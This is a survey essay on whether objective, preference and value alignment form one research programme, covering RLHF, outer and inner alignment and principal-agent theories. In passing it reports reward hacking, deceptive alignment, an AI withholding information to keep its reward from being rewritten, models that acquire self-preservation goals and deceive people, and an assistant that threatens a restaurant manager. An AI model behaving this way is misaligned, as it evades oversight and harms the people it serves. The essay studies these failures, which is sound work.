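# Unifying frameworks for AI alignment: whether objective, preference and value alignment form one programme

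## Objective, preference and value alignment

AI alignment is research into how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want, or what people would have good reason to want. Some alignment researchers fine-tune chatbots on human ratings, some search neural networks for unintended goals, and others write moral philosophy or draft rules for AI companies. Several groups have proposed unifying frameworks, which treat multiple alignment problems as parts of one programme with shared concepts, representations or methods. Their critics reply that AI systems fail in distinct ways, each with its own cause and remedy, and that merging the problems makes those differences harder to see.

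Most of the argument concerns three problems.

Objective alignment means making both the objective that developers train a system on and the objective that the system learns to pursue match what the developers intended. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) recounts the standard example of failure, in which developers trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles, scoring highly, and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal or test without doing the intended task.

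Preference alignment means training a system towards the outputs that people choose or rate higher. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, a language model and forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model still sometimes gave long hedging answers to simple questions, which the people asking would presumably not have picked.

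Value alignment means making a system act according to values or principles that people can justify, not just its users' preferences. Gabriel points out that many people have preferences about others' private behaviour, including their sexuality. A system that gave those preferences the same weight as any others would help restrict the lives of the people they target.

That last system would still fail even if it worked exactly as its designers intended and had flawless data about what people prefer. The CoastRunners agent failed although nobody disagreed about the point of a boat race. So a system can succeed at one kind of alignment and fail at another, which is some reason to keep them separate. But in all three examples, people set or measured one target and would have endorsed a different one. Much of the dispute is about whether that similarity is deep enough to be useful.

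### Outer and inner alignment

Objective alignment can fail in two places, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the usual names for them. Programmers specify an objective, a formula that scores a neural network's behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to improve the score. The outer alignment problem is the gap between what the programmers intended and the objective they specified, and the inner alignment problem is the gap between that objective and the one the trained network pursues.

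CoastRunners is an outer failure, since the score rewarded something other than finishing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the general mechanism in a 2014 statement reposted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Suppose a system optimises a function of $n$ variables, but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, with $k<n$. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective does not penalise this. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them, even if the system does well on its objective.

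Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner failure with a toy example. An agent learns to navigate mazes under an objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, that gives a reward of 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. In training, every door happens to be red, so $O_{\text{base}}$ is equivalent to a different objective, $O_{\text{alt}}$, that gives 1 for reaching anything red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the door or, just as competently, to the red objects. In the second case, the agent has learned $O_{\text{alt}}$ even though the programmers specified the right objective.

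An outer failure calls for a better objective, but rewriting the objective would do nothing for the maze agent, which needs some blue doors in its training or an inspection of what it has learned. A perfect training score would not have revealed the problem, because an agent pursuing either objective would earn one. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a variant they call deceptive alignment, in which a system learns to model the training objective and optimises for it only as a means to some other end.

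"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines inner alignment only for mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that search through possible outputs or plans and rank them by an objective represented inside the network. Many networks, such as ordinary image classifiers, are produced by optimisation but do not generally optimise for anything themselves. People often use "inner alignment" more loosely, for any case in which training instils a goal other than the specified one.

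### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some tasks, such as giving a helpful answer, have no obvious formula for success, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to train a model. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, and hired 40 contractors. First they collected demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked alternative outputs from the model for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer by predicting how the contractors would judge it. Finally the language model answered a third set of about 31,000 prompts, without human labels, while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to score higher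 on the reward model. Developers can repeat the last two steps as often as they like.

The contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for respectful text. The models did not improve significantly on two standard tests of social bias. These results come from one family of models from 2022, so they are limited evidence, but they suggest that training on preferences can improve some of the things people value without improving others.

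RLHF also shows how the three kinds of alignment overlap. The reward model is a specified objective, so it can be wrong, and the language model can learn something other than what the reward model rewards. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

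Developers now use many variants of RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that RLHF is part of a larger family called preference fine-tuning, which includes methods that adjust the language model directly on the preference data. Those methods skip the intermediate reward model, so there is no separate objective to inspect.

### What to align with, and who decides

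Gabriel divides the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles to encode.

Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the view that engineers could solve the technical part of alignment first and load in whatever values society settled on later. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward over time. Some moral theories, above all act utilitarianism, have the same structure, but others do not. A right, for instance, limits what anyone may do to a person in pursuit of a greater total, and it may be hard to guarantee that a system built to maximise will respect one. The choice of training method could thus narrow the choice of values, though Gabriel raises this only as a possibility. His supporting point that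 some theories require an agent to grasp what a reason is, which was beyond most artificial agents in 2020, is now dated because language models can discuss reasons at length. The worry about maximisation still applies, since developers train these models to score highly on something.

Engineers also cannot avoid the normative part of alignment by having a system learn values from data. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour it should observe, and whether to leave out people who behave appallingly.

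As to the target itself, Gabriel goes through six candidates, most of which respond to trouble with the one before:

1. Instructions: the agent does what I tell it to do. The trouble is literalism. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and got it.
2. Expressed intentions: the agent does what I mean. This takes a good grasp of language and of the culture behind it, and my intentions may themselves be misinformed, foolish or cruel. A system that acts at superhuman speed may also have to decide before I have formed any intention.
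3. Revealed preferences: the agent does what my behaviour shows I prefer. But a large set of reward functions will fit the same behaviour, and emergencies are too rare to reveal much. People also choose things that harm them, and people who have had little all their lives may learn to want little.
4. Informed preferences: the agent does what I would want if I were rational and well informed. Someone now has to correct the preferences that people actually show, and a rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt others.
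5. Interests: the agent does what is objectively best for me. Stealing may be in my interest, and making a scapegoat of an innocent person may be in the interest of a whole society. Neither is thereby permissible.
6. Values: the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

Gabriel favours the last entry, values, partly because it can include the others. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, would leave people free to direct a system as they wish unless doing so would harm someone else. RLHF is close to the third entry, revealed preferences, although it learns from ratings that people give on request rather than from how they live. Objective alignment is the technical problem that remains whichever target one picks, so it has no entry of its own.

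According to Gabriel, choosing values as the target of alignment still leaves open which values to use and who has the right to select them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that researchers have mostly imagined one system serving one operator. But a widely used system has many principals, meaning people or bodies on whose behalf it acts or whose interests should count in how it acts. These principals disagree, and they need a way to agree on principles together if some are not to impose their views on the rest, which makes alignment partly a political problem.

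One can therefore add an institutional layer to the technical and normative layers, covering how the organisations and rules around a system set and enforce its target. Problems can arise at this layer even when the engineering works. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, mention recommender systems that maximise clicks, as their designers intended, but that critics call misaligned with social cohesion or truthfulness. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher on existential risk, raises the prospect that AI systems could end up aligned with companies whose fundamental concern is profit rather than people.

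When several AI agents work together, this layer also includes the rules among them. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 200 publications and concludes that value alignment in such systems is a matter of governance, both in how agents interact and in how people organise them. It arranges values in nested levels, with universal ethics at the top, then the values of nations and industries, then those of particular organisations. Some writers use the term "sociotechnical alignment" when they judge a system together with the people and institutions that use it. A proposal called full-stack alignment would simultaneously align AI systems and institutions with what people value.

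### How one word came to cover all this

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene. He wrote that anyone using such a machine must first make sure that its built-in goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just an imitation of it. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to wage war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Both examples are failures of outer alignment, a term introduced decades later.

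A 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" drew little notice, according to a short history by one contributor to *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong forum discussion. The phrase caught on after Russell, in the 2014 statement that FHI reposted, wrote of the need to solve "the value alignment problem". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group focused on the dangers of superhuman AI, adopted the word "alignment" the same year. It is unclear who first suggested it. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, another forum discussion, a participant writing for MIRI recalls that Russell proposed it to them. Another participant had just asked Russell in person, and Russell said he did not coin it.

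According to the same discussion, MIRI dropped "value" from the phrase because its researchers wanted a broad term and did not want people to mistake the problem of learning values for the whole of alignment. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and they set three challenges: getting a system to pursue its goals reliably, specifying good goals, and making it cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. Taylor et al. (2016) likewise include work on systems that avoid serious harm even when their objective is somewhat wrong. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), gives the broadest definition of the three in *AI alignment*, where the term covers the whole question of how to build advanced AI so that running it has good outcomes in the real world,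 and value alignment is the main subproblem.

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), under which an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is now usually called intent alignment. If A buys apples because it believes that H likes them, and H in fact prefers oranges, A is still aligned but mistaken about H's preferences. The definition excludes the problems of working out what is right and knowing enough to succeed, which Christiano thought were less urgent and likely to need different techniques. He adds that he had earlier used "alignment" in a broader sense. At the end of that year, Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, still found no single accepted definition in the literature.

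Language models then became products, but GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text and did not reliably follow instructions. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes a workaround in which a user who wanted the French for "apple" would type a list of fruits with their translations and let the model continue it. Fine-tuning made such tricks unnecessary. Ouyang and colleagues described models that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users", and many engineers came to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what one wants.

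This idea differs from Christiano's. A chatbot that invents a fact is misaligned in the sense of Ouyang and colleagues, but in Christiano's sense it may be aligned and simply wrong. Jha and colleagues call the newer usage "Alignment as Fine-Tuning" and class it as a form of reliability at tasks.

MIRI deliberately chose "alignment" as a broad word because its researchers cared about the outcome and were open-minded about what would achieve it. Engineers later used it for a narrower task. Given that history, the shared name is poor evidence that objective, preference and value alignment are one problem, and the case for unifying them has to rest on something else.

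### Three claims that a unifying framework can make

People who propose to unify alignment may be claiming any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

They may claim that the problems share a structure, so that each is an instance of one abstract problem. Carroll made an early claim of this sort when he cast all the approaches in his survey as versions of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a person and a machine pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) argues that the real cause of value-alignment problems is asymmetric information, where one party knows something relevant that the other does not. The natural way to test such claims is to argue conceptually about whether the abstract problem fits each case without stretching and still distinguishes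 the red-door agent from the CoastRunners agent. A structure loose enough to fit everything may yield no particular recommendation. Studies of the research literature provide less direct evidence. If people working on the different problems use one another's concepts and results, that mildly suggests a common structure, though researchers who ignore each other may just be missing it.

A bolder claim is that the problems can share a representation of values, so that one written account of what people value could be used to train a model, interpret a user's request and judge a company's policy. The leading candidates are thick models of value, which are structured representations that specify what counts as a value or norm and why people hold it, without fixing which values are right. This claim needs evidence of its own, because two problems could have the same structure and still need different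 representations. Researchers can train a system on such a representation and check its conduct in situations that the training did not cover. They can also run public trials to see whether people recognise their own values in what has been written down. Building the representation from behaviour alone is risky, given Gabriel's point about revealed preferences and the many reward functions that fit the same choices.

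The remaining claim is that success in one layer depends on success in the others. The layers could depend on each other without sharing a structure or representation, just as a safe flight depends on both the engine and air traffic control. To test for dependence, researchers have to change one layer without intervening on the others, then check whether success in the others changes. The InstructGPT results are a small example, since better preference scores came with less toxicity but no less bias. Multi-agent experiments can show whether systems that behave well alone also behave well in a group, and whether changing the group's rules helps. Incidents in deployed systems are realistic because they involve all the layers at once, but this also makes it hard to tell which layer failed. Jha and colleagues argue that a measure that promotes alignment in one sense can be counterproductive in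 another. If they are right, the layers are connected, and a single programme would have to trade them off against each other.

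## Theories that find one structure in all alignment problems

The best-developed candidate for a structure that all alignment problems share is the principal-agent problem from economics. A principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as a worker. The agent has different goals and knows things that the principal does not, so it may not do what the principal wanted. Misaligned AI looks like another instance of this problem, with an AI system as the agent and a user, a company or the public as the principal.

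### What the principal does not know

Economists distinguish three gaps in the principal's knowledge.

Hidden action, or moral hazard, means that the principal cannot observe what the agent does after taking on the task. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. Hard work yields $2,000 of gold with probability 2/3 and $500 otherwise, and shirking reverses the odds. A miner on a fixed wage gains nothing from effort, so he shirks, and the owner can expect $1,000 before paying the wage. If the owner adds a $100 bonus for the larger find, working hard raises the miner's expected pay by about $33, and he will work hard if that more than makes up for the effort. The owner's expected profit before the wage then rises to about $1,433, even though the owner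 still cannot observe the miner's effort.

Hidden information, or adverse selection, arises when the agent has characteristics the principal cannot discover before delegating. For example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is sound, but the buyer does not. Buyers therefore offer only the price of an average car, so people with good cars stop selling. According to *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025), an organisation that adopts a pre-trained language model is in the buyer's position, because it cannot tell how well aligned the model is without further information.

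Non-verifiability means that both parties may know what happened but cannot prove it to a third party, such as a court, so their contract cannot make payment depend on it.

These gaps matter as much as the conflict of goals. In the idealised model, a principal who could see and prove everything could write a contract that made a selfish agent behave well. An agent who shares the principal's goals may still act wrongly if only the principal knows some crucial fact. The philosopher Travis LaCroix concludes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem among humans.

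### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies these economic ideas to reinforcement learning. A reward function assigns a value to every action in every situation. Its counterpart in economics is the complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent and the principal perfectly.

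In practice, people can rarely write a complete contract. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Drafters cannot think of everything, and thinking takes time and money. They also cannot write enforceable terms about things no court could verify. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more.

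Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels in AI for most of the reasons contracts are incomplete. Designers fail to foresee side effects, stop refining a reward because engineering is expensive, or want something no known learning method can capture. They may also release a system early and plan to revise its reward later. The parallel is weakest for gaps that come from bargaining, since machines do not negotiate their reward functions. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward rather than treat each gap as a mistake.

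It may therefore be better to reward an easily measured goal less strongly than one could. In an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. A fixed salary may be better, even though the school could easily reward the scores. Similarly, it is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for making room for other drivers, so the car may drive better overall with a weaker reward for speed.

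*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) turns this into a general result about AI. A system's output has $N$ qualities, and its evaluation measures only the first $K$. People value quality $i$ at $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards each measured quality at $r_i > 0$. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. It acts as if quality $i$ had a weight of $(1-\lambda)w_i$, plus $\lambda r_i$ if the quality is measured, where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives behaviour. The ratio of this weight to the true value $w_i$ is $1-\lambda$ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. Since the budget is fixed, effort moves from the unmeasured qualities to the measured ones.

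For instance, suppose people value two qualities equally at 1, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation measures only one of them, rewards it at its true value of 1, and has $\lambda = 1/2$. The system's weights are then 1 and 1/2, so it spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality, when an even split would be best. This split loses about 5% of the achievable value, even though the evaluation contains no error about the quality it measures.

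The result depends on the assumption that effort on one quality does not improve another. For example, if training a model to be accurate also made it more candid, the loss could shrink or disappear.

Wang and Huang also identify an advantage of AI over human contracts. Nobody can inspect exactly how a manager's pay responds to each aspect of her work, but engineers can often calculate how a reward model responds to each quality of an answer. They can then compare $r_i$ with $w_i$ before releasing the system. But $w_i$ has to come from experts or users, so engineers cannot make this comparison until someone has settled what people value. The comparison also becomes harder as systems gain tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of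 tools, the share of qualities it covers tends towards zero.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work mostly conceptual. It uses a principal-agent model to derive a practical method for improving a language model's alignment as it generates answers, so the analogy can at least produce techniques.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasize most how people deal with gaps in contracts. For example, a worker's contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it. The contract does not mention vases, but law and custom supply an implied term. She expects that if she broke the vase, she would have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for the number of boxes it carries would knock the vase over.

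They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will likewise need help from outside the reward function. They propose that a robot learn to predict what a community would condemn, and count predicted condemnation against an action. Writing the community's norms into the machine would, they think, be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The vase may not matter if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but it may matter a great deal if it is sacred to those patients. Today's language models can readily predict that people will object to a broken vase, so more of the difficulty now lies in making a system act on the prediction.

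Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this a separate research programme from learning human preferences. Norms emerge from how members of a group respond to one another, so no list of individual preferences will contain them. Their theory explains objective and value alignment in the same way, but it separates the methods for preference alignment from those for value alignment.

### Direct and social alignment

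In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) treat the distinction between direct and social alignment as central. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference consists of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them, such as the harm that a contract between two parties can do to their neighbours.

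Two of their examples involve the same recommender but different kinds of alignment failure, which nobody could tell apart by studying the recommender. Mark builds it to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In the first example, he did not want this and is dismayed, so the failure is one of direct alignment. In the second, he finds out and carries on. The system is then doing what its operator wants, so the failure is one of social alignment.

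In direct alignment, the operator must determine the goal, convey it to the system, and get the system to implement it. A phone assistant fails at the second step when its owner asks it to call Jon, meaning his brother Jonathan, and it calls his boss instead. Social alignment takes the same three steps, but the first is to determine the goals of everyone affected. If society had a complete set of preferences and operated the system itself, social alignment would reduce to direct alignment.

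Society has no single consistent set of preferences. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering, in which people may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. They define a system as socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings people generally agree on. This definition is workable but undemanding, because the more a society disagrees, the fewer rankings there are to contradict. In a bitterly divided society, almost any system would meet it.

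Korinek and Balwit say that the two kinds of alignment need different approaches to governance. Direct alignment mostly needs more robust implementation, while social alignment needs laws, taxes or social norms because the operator may have no reason to want it. Society can impose those norms on operators or directly on AI systems. Imposing them on AI systems is useful when an operator ignores the rules, or means well but cannot fully control the system.

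### A recommender with two faults

An invented example with simple numbers shows how the repairs differ. A recommender determines how many hours $h$ a person spends on a platform each day. The operator's true profit is $6h - h^2$, since extra hours eventually drive users and advertisers away. Each hour also costs other people 2, through polarisation, for example. Ignoring all other effects, the net social value is

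$$(6h - h^2) - 2h = 4h - h^2.$$

The operator cannot measure long-run profit directly, so engineers train the system on a proxy based on clicks, $8h - h^2$, which overstates what an hour is worth. An expression of the form $ah - h^2$ is greatest at $h = a/2$, which gives the following results.

| What the system maximises | Hours | Operator's profit before any charge | Cost to others | Net social value |
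|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, $8h - h^2$ | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| True profit, $6h - h^2$ | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| True profit less a charge of 2 an hour, $4h - h^2$ | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Replacing the proxy with true profit is a technical repair. The operator gains 1, and everyone else happens to benefit too. After that, nothing is left to fix at the technical layer, because at three hours the system does exactly what its operator wants.

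The charge is an institutional repair that makes the operator want two hours of use instead of three, but it does not change the system by itself. If the engineers kept training with the old proxy, use would stay at four hours and the charge would take the whole profit of 8. The operator would then have a strong reason to change the training objective, but engineers would have to make the change.

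The number 2 comes from the normative layer, because somebody has to decide that polarisation counts as a cost, and how large a cost, before anyone can set the charge. Korinek and Balwit would call the proxy a failure of direct alignment and the remaining hour a failure of social alignment.

### LaCroix's three axes

LaCroix tries to fit all of this into one definition. The value alignment problem, as he defines it, arises from interactions in which a human principal delegates tasks to an AI agent. It can arise whenever (a) the agent's objective function is misaligned with the true objective of the principal or principals, or (b) there are informational asymmetries between principal and agent. He then describes three axes along which misalignment can vary:

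- The objectives axis is how accurately the system's formal objective captures what its principals really want.
- The information axis is how well the principals can observe, understand and verify what the system does.
- The principals axis is how many different people have a stake. It includes "shareholders", by which LaCroix means everyone involved in building, running, regulating or using the system, and "stakeholders", meaning everyone it affects.

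In the recommender, the proxy is a fault on the objectives axis and the harm to others is a fault on the principals axis. The information axis would also apply if the operator could not tell that the proxy was wrong, or if a regulator could not find out how much harm an hour does.

LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal, meaning that each can fail alone and that improving one does not guarantee an improvement in the others. Correcting the proxy, for example, can leave the harm to others in place. He still thinks the axes interact in practice, and his main example is predictive policing, where a model learns from arrest records to predict crime. Arrests partly measure where the police have been, so the model sends police back to the same districts. They make more arrests there, and the new records confirm the prediction. The bad proxy produces misleading information, and the residents who suffer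 most have the least access to the model and the least chance to correct it. Improvements can also conflict, as when consulting more groups helps on the principals axis but makes the objective harder to specify.

LaCroix uses the axes to criticise Gabriel's division of alignment into a normative part, which chooses the target objective, and a technical part, which implements it. LaCroix argues that both parts therefore belong mainly on the objectives axis. The division implies that alignment will follow once people have found and encoded the right values. It leaves out failures that come from secrecy, unequal resources and conflicts over authority.

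The recommender example supports much of this. Even if everyone agreed that the harm to others counts, and engineers knew how to hold use at two hours, the operator would still earn 9 at three hours and only 8 at two. The obstacle would then be the operator's incentive rather than moral disagreement or technical difficulty.

Still, LaCroix puts too much on one axis. Gabriel also asks who has the right to select the values, which is a normative question about principals. Opacity is partly technical too, since developers with full access to a neural network often cannot tell why it behaves as it does. LaCroix's definition has only two conditions, and the third axis, which specifies whose objective condition (a) refers to, enters through the plural in "principals". His argument shows that a technical and a normative layer are not enough without an institutional one, but it does not show that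 the first two are the same.

The information condition makes the definition very broad. In Christiano's example, a system buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges. The system has intent alignment, but this can still be an alignment problem under LaCroix's definition because the operator knows something the system does not. A theory that covers both honest mistakes like this one and the exploitation of a proxy has to distinguish them before it can recommend anything.

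### Baum's taxonomy and the shopping that never gets done

LaCroix asks where misalignment comes from, while Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, asks what people mean when they call a system aligned. Baum argues that they need to specify three things. The aim is the kind of standard the system should meet, such as safety, ethics, law or the user's intent. The scope is whether that standard applies to the outcome, to how the system achieves it, or to both. The constituency is the person or group from whose point of view they judge the system.

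Baum's argument for separating aims starts with a story in which philosophers discover the correct moral theory. A sign in the sky confirms it, everyone accepts it, and engineers encode it in all AI agents. The Jones family then sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but it never comes back because it and all the other robots are away digging wells and distributing medical supplies. The theory requires agents without moral standing to always help those in greatest need before they run errands for fairly privileged people.

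These robots have pure value alignment but are useless to their owners. The story removes the two usual worries about values, that people disagree and that one person's values conflict. It still leaves what Baum calls normative pluralism, the fact that morality, law, custom and a user's intentions are different sources of demands. Agreement about one of them does not settle what the others require.

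One could reply that if the theory is correct, the robots are doing the right thing and the Joneses have no legitimate complaint. Baum answers that morality may not require people to be saints and may permit them to own a tool that gives some weight to their wishes. But this answer partly undermines the story. If the correct theory permits the Joneses to have a shopping robot, the engineers were wrong to give the robot duties that override its owners' permissions. The conflict would then lie within morality, between the robots' duties and their owners' permissions. The story works best as a warning that knowing the right values does not settle what role a machine should have.

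The distinction between outcome and execution is easier to defend. For example, Peter asks his AI assistant to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant. The assistant gets the table, but it may have done so by threatening the shift manager. If Peter doesn't mind, the assistant is aligned with him in both outcome and execution, but it has violated standards that nearly everyone else holds. The recommender calculation leaves out execution. It would give the same score to two systems that both hold use at two hours, even if one did so by suggesting fewer videos and the other by showing users false health warnings.

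Baum also defines alignment in general terms. A system is more aligned with an aim, by a given standard, when a larger share of its behaviour in the relevant contexts is consistent with that standard. This definition fits every kind of alignment, mainly because it does not specify the aim or the standard. Baum allows that the standards may make incompatible demands, so that no system could perfectly satisfy them all.

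### Goals that nobody programmed

A useful theory of alignment should distinguish the CoastRunners boat, which exploited a badly chosen score, from the maze agent that had the right reward but learned to seek red objects instead of doors. The principal-agent theories have trouble accounting for the maze agent.

LaCroix contrasts human agents, who bring their own values to a job, with artificial agents, which have no inherent values. Their "values" are objective functions that people program. But nobody programmed the maze agent to seek red objects, and it did not have that goal before training. It acquired the goal because every door in its training happened to be red.

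LaCroix places failures of inner alignment, such as this one, on the information axis because, he writes, the problem is that the principal cannot observe or interpret the system's internal state. But if the programmers could read the maze agent's goals perfectly, they would discover the problem, and the agent would still seek red objects until they retrained it. Poor information explains why a wrong goal survives until deployment, but the agent acquires that goal because of its training data.

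The theory can account for this if "the agent's objective" in condition (a) is amended to mean the objective the system actually pursues. A wrongly learned goal is then a fault on the objectives axis, and the information axis covers the difficulty of detecting it. LaCroix could still say that AI systems have no inherent values, meaning values they held before anyone trained them, but he would have to give up the claim that their values are simply the ones people programmed.

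The other two accounts need similar work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that an AI system and its designer share a goal in principle, but that their interests can conflict once training on a particular reward has begun. A powerful system might even withhold information to stop people from rewriting its reward. This explains a system that keeps pursuing a bad reward, but not one that departs from a good reward. Korinek and Balwit could classify the maze agent as a failure to convey the goal, since it pursues something its operator did not intend, or as a failure to implement the goal, since they include reliability outside the training conditions in that step. They acknowledge that the steps are not clearly separate.

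Rauba and colleagues reject the premise more directly. They cite experiments on language models as evidence that AI agents can acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people to pursue them. If so, AI agents resemble human agents more than LaCroix allows, and economists' tools for managing people should be more useful. How far trained models acquire such goals is an empirical question, which can't be settled by analysing the structure.

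### Whether one structure means one set of methods

Even if every alignment problem is a principal-agent problem, a remedy that works for one may not work for another. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) examines whether the standard remedies from economics and law work for AI agents. The miner's bonus works because the miner wants money, but an AI system may not care about money. Engineers might be able to build one that does, but its interests would then compete with its user's, which is the conflict the bonus was meant to manage. Incentives also can't fix the many AI failures that come from a lack of competence, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's refund policy because the question is unfamiliar. Monitoring transfers somewhat better, although AI agents may work too fast and at too large a scale for people to follow, and any AI monitors would have their own weaknesses.

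Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, are more optimistic about incentives and propose paying AI agents by results. They describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues in which a user wants a strong language model to do a task, but the AI service prefers to save money by using a weak one, and the user cannot see which it picks. The best contract required inspection only of short answers. It paid $0.47 for a short answer that compared well with a reference answer and $0.03 for any long answer. The user did 14% better than under the best simpler contract, which paid by length alone.

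Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen concede that their assumption about what AI agents want rests partly on conflating the agents with the companies that provide them. The company, which chooses how the service selects a model, is the party most likely to care about the $0.47. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contracts could discipline AI providers, but much weaker evidence that they could correct a model's goals. Similarly, in the recommender case, the charge changed what the operator wanted, but engineers still had to change the system.

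Another remedy from economics is for the principal to sell the agent the whole project, which works if the agent knows its own costs, does not mind risk and can afford the price. The agent then keeps all the returns and has every reason to make good decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the equivalent for an AI system is to give it the true human utility function. But nobody knows how to write that function down, so the remedy assumes that the problem has already been solved. They suggest a partial version in which designers reward a system according to its wider effects on the business, such as advertising revenue or bad publicity. In the recommender example, selling the firm to the system would mean training it on true profit, which would lead to three hours of use and leave the cost to others in place.

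Economists have also disagreed with AI researchers about what the analogy predicts. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Christiano's fear of humans gradually losing control to influence-seeking AI systems does not fit the large literature on agency failures. A reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, pointed out that agents do betray their principals fully when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals to stop powerful AI systems from abusing their position. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a forum post co-written by Tom Davidson, found that the economic results do not transfer easily, partly because the models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals. The reply to Hanson is some evidence that the layers depend on one another, since findings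 about well-behaved human agents may hold only where courts and competitors constrain them.

LaCroix describes value alignment as a class of problems rather than one problem with one solution, and considers talk of "solving" it a category mistake. Each axis has its own institutions: safety boards and liability rules for objectives, audits and incident reports for information, and public consultation for principals. On this reading, the shared structure helps people identify which fault they are dealing with, and therefore which specialists they need.

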